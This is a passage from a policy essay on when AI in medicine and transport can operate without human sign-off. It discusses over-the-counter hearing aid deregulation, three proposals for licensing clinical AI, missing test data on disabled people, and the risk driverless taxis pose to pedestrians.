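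Intervention can work well without a person on the spot if the system has a safe state to fall back on. A car can pull over. A prescription service can refuse to renew and send the patient to a doctor, although refusal is safe only if the doctor can see her before the pills run out. A therapy chatbot has no such state, because ending a conversation with a suicidal user could be the most dangerous thing it does. It needs a person to hand the user to, so the shortage of clinicians is still a problem, though far fewer may be enough.

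Developer liability may assign responsibility more fairly than sign-off does. Crootof and colleagues say an overseer with little control can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure and protecting the companies that designed and sold the system. A doctor who approves hundreds of renewals a day could easily become one. A company that accepts liability, as the maker of the eye software has, can also do more than any single doctor to fix a recurring fault. But liability is worth little if the company can no longer pay, and it gives patients nobody to question about the decision. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a right to contest a decision can serve people's dignity without a human in every case.

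An undo period can't make up for missing consent once an agent has shared the user's medical history with a website. Practical help is the hardest of the human's jobs to replace with a rule or a payment, because it takes equipment or a person, such as an attendant at busy stops.

If a human is required in order to protect jobs, no safety assurance can take their place. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, which a person fills just by being there. They cite the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who argues that work matters to people's self-worth and to their communities, and that wages support the whole economy.

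A city could protect drivers' incomes more directly by charging a levy on driverless taxi trips and paying the money to drivers who lose work. If each taxi made two trips an hour around the clock, a levy of $2 a trip would raise about $35,000 a year per car. A minimum-wage monitor in the same car would cost about $149,000 a year. The levy would not replace the work itself, but it would be much less likely to keep the service out, and the city could debate the two aims separately.

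### Hearing aids without an audiologist

The United States has already dropped a requirement to buy one kind of medical device through a professional. Until 2022, state laws generally required people to buy hearing aids through a licensed audiologist or dispenser. A 1977 federal rule also called for a medical examination first, though adults could waive it, and the FDA stopped enforcing the rule for adults in 2016. A pair of hearing aids, including the professional's services, often cost more than $4,000, and most people who could have benefited from hearing aids didn't have them.

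Congress ordered the FDA in 2017 to allow over-the-counter hearing aids, and the FDA's rule took effect in October 2022. Adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss can now buy hearing aids in a shop or online without an examination, prescription or fitting. States can't again require a professional for these devices. Children and people with severe hearing loss still need a professional.

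The FDA replaced parts of the professional's job with limits built into the product. The main danger is that a badly adjusted hearing aid could damage the user's remaining hearing by being too loud, so the rule caps output at 111 decibels, or 117 for devices that automatically reduce amplification as sounds get louder. The FDA first proposed 115 and 120 but lowered both after objections. The rule also limits how deep the device can sit in the ear and requires a volume control.

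Labels can also replace some of what an audiologist does. Manufacturers must print advice on the box to see a doctor about warning signs such as pain, dizziness, fluid from the ear, sudden hearing loss or a clear difference between the two ears. They must also print their return policy there, although the rule doesn't require them to accept returns. A label is a weaker check than an examination. An audiologist might notice that one ear is much worse, which can be a sign of a tumour, but a buyer might miss this or not read the box.

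Two randomised trials suggest that many people can do without an audiologist's fitting. In 2017 Humes and colleagues published a trial of 154 older adults in Indiana. Some got full audiologist care, some chose their own pre-programmed hearing aids, and some got devices that did not amplify. Those who chose for themselves benefited about as much as those with an audiologist, but only 55% of them wanted to keep their hearing aids after the trial, compared with 81% of the audiologist group. In 2023 De Sousa and colleagues published a South African trial in which 64 adults used the same model of hearing aid, set up either by an audiologist or by themselves with an app. After six weeks, the researchers found no meaningful difference between the groups in reported benefit or in understanding speech against background noise.

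Both trials recruited volunteers and were too small to detect rare harm, such as a missed tumour. They also provide little evidence about people who can't handle a tiny device or use a smartphone app. These people may need an audiologist's practical help more than her expertise.

Prices clearly fell, with some pairs costing a few hundred dollars, but it is less clear that access rose much. In a 2023 survey for the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, which represents audiologists, only about 2% of adults aged 40 and over with hearing difficulties said they had bought one of the new devices. The survey was early, though, and in September 2024 the FDA authorised Apple software that turns some of its earbuds, which many people already owned, into hearing aids. Stigma and not noticing one's own hearing loss probably hold people back too. As with the eye exams, removing the professional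 made a cheaper service possible but did not ensure that people would use it.

Hearing aids are also an unusually easy case. The buyer can hear when the sound is wrong and take the device out, and a badly fitted one rarely hurts anyone else. By contrast, a patient can't tell when software has misread her retinal scan, and a pedestrian can't switch off a driverless taxi. The precedent therefore supports removing the professional where users can notice and undo mistakes and a physical limit rules out the worst harm, but it gives much less support to autonomous prescribing.

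### Three proposals for deciding

Changing the rules for hearing aids, a single kind of product, took an act of Congress and five years of rule-making. Several groups have proposed general tests for clinical AI, and each has a view about how fast the technology should spread.

In November 2025 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American nonprofit that evaluates health technology, held a workshop on how to expand autonomous blood pressure treatment and mental health chatbots. PHTI lists participants from health systems, insurers, technology companies, universities, investment firms and federal agencies, but does not mention patient organisations. The participants felt strongly that regulators should compare AI with the care people in a place now receive, which may be poor or non-existent, instead of with ideal care. Only about one in four American adults with high blood pressure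 has it under control, so ideal care would be a misleading comparison for most of them.

The participants also wanted minimum safety standards, which could tighten if harm increased. They disagreed about how much evidence to require and whether to start with low-risk patients or those who stand to gain most.

The second proposal treats the AI like a trainee doctor. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set it out in a medical journal in April 2026, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed Bergman about it. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic, with human clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for a limited range of tasks, renewed every one or two years.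 Bergman also favours autonomy for AI, arguing that only AI working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, goes furthest. Its model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Medical Services Act*, whose stated philosophy is "pro-innovation, pro-safety", would license companies to provide care by AI, with a provisional period of up to two years. The bill presumes that an AI service is allowed unless someone identifies a specific safety risk backed by data. Any rule restricting what the AI may do would need a two-thirds vote of the licensing board.

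| Question | PHTI | Staged licence | Cicero bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the AI compared with? | The care people there now get | The median exam candidate, then an adequate record in the clinic | A reasonably careful human in the same specialty |
| What must it do before working alone? | Meet a safety minimum, with more evidence for riskier uses | Pass exams and a supervised period | Get a provisional licence, then meet the board's benchmarks for a full one |
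| Who answers for harm? | Developers may have to | The clinic or hospital carries much of the responsibility | The licensed company, with insurance and a bond |
| What happens later? | Continuous monitoring | Renewal every one or two years | Annual performance reports |

Whether software passes can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose software catches 80% of cases of an eye disease, local family doctors catch 60% and specialists catch 90%. In a town with no specialist, the software would pass PHTI's comparison but probably fail the Cicero bill's benchmark, which is stricter on paper. PHTI's comparison better reflects what the patient stands to gain, but without a firm minimum it would permit the worst software where care is worst. That would strengthen the objection that poor patients get software while rich ones get doctors.

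The Cicero bill's procedures are much looser than its benchmark. If the board missed its deadline, usually 90 days, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically get a temporary provisional licence. Limits on patient numbers or regions would not apply to people in areas short of doctors, or to those who can't get timely care. But these patients would need a referral or statement from a licensed physician, so someone with no doctor could again be shut out.

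The bill would require insurance comparable to a human specialist's. But during the provisional period, it would cap compensation for non-financial harm, such as pain, unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Such a cap hurts people with low earnings most, including many disabled and retired people, because they have little lost income to claim.

The staged licence has a more convincing path to independence, but the exam is its weakest part. Today's models are very good at exam questions, and a high score doesn't show that an AI will notice when a frightened patient leaves something out. The supervised period would reveal more, but reviewers would have to work remotely in Bergman's example, a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. A new federal office would also have to exist before any licence could be issued. Bergman also wants each health system to check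 the AI's results on its own patients, because a good report from the vendor doesn't guarantee good performance there.

Green's alternative starts with whether a government agency should use the algorithm at all. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works and win public approval. He would allow mostly automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little individual judgement. Grading a retinal photograph might qualify, but therapy for someone in crisis would not. Excluded people would have a chance to speak before the agency decides whether to use the algorithm, but the process could also prolong their wait for help.

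### Disabled people missing from the test data

An AI can pass any of these tests on average and still be dangerous for a small group. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 1% of ordinary cases but in 20% of cases involving people with a particular disability, and those cases make up 2% of the test. Its overall error rate is about 1.4%, so it would pass a test that allows 2%.

Reporting the group's results separately helps only if the test includes enough people from the group. A test of 1,000 people would include 20 of them. Even if the system made no errors on those 20, its true error rate for the group could still be as high as 14%, by the calculation used for Utah's trial. To bring that limit down to 1%, developers would need to test the system on about 300 people from the group and find no errors. For a rare disability, they might have to recruit nationwide.

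None of the three proposals firmly requires this. The Cicero bill requires its board to arrange bias audits, but its benchmarks only "may include" results for subgroups. PHTI wants extra protection for high-risk patients. The staged licence relies on local checks, but one rural clinic may see only two or three people with a given disability in a year.

Leaving an untested group off the label protects its members from the software but shuts them out again, as the age limit on tuberculosis software does to children. A better rule would require human sign-off only for that group while the developer gathers the missing evidence by a fixed date. This would take far less professional time than sign-off for everyone. It would also use people for something Crootof and colleagues think they do better, which is adjusting a general rule to someone's unusual circumstances. The human's accuracy with this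 group needs testing too, since a doctor may also have seen few such patients.

### Risk to people who gain nothing

All three proposals concern medicine, where the person who bears most of the risk is usually the person who might benefit. The Cicero bill requires a patient to acknowledge that an autonomous AI is treating her. A driverless taxi puts pedestrians at risk without asking them to acknowledge it, and comparing the taxi with the passenger's realistic alternative does not account for them. If a blind passenger would otherwise stay at home, almost any taxi ride slightly increases the risk to pedestrians.

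It would be unfair to ban her trip for that reason, since sighted people also add to the traffic when they drive and don't need pedestrians' permission. A fairer standard would require the car to be at least as safe for people outside it as a competent human driver, per mile and on the same kinds of road. BikeMN's stricter standard, that automated cars be the best drivers on the road, seems a reasonable aim for a whole fleet, because one software fault can endanger people in every city at once.

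A safer car can increase the total danger if people use it a lot. If driverless taxis are half as likely as human drivers to hit a pedestrian per mile, but cheap fares double the miles driven, pedestrians are no safer overall. A city should track the total number of injuries to people outside the cars as well as the rate per mile. If injuries rise, it can limit the number of taxis or their speed without putting a person back in each taxi.

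Medicine has bystanders too, but they sometimes gain from removing the human. Someone with undiagnosed tuberculosis can infect her family. If she would otherwise get no X-ray, her family is safer when software reads one, even though it will miss some cases.
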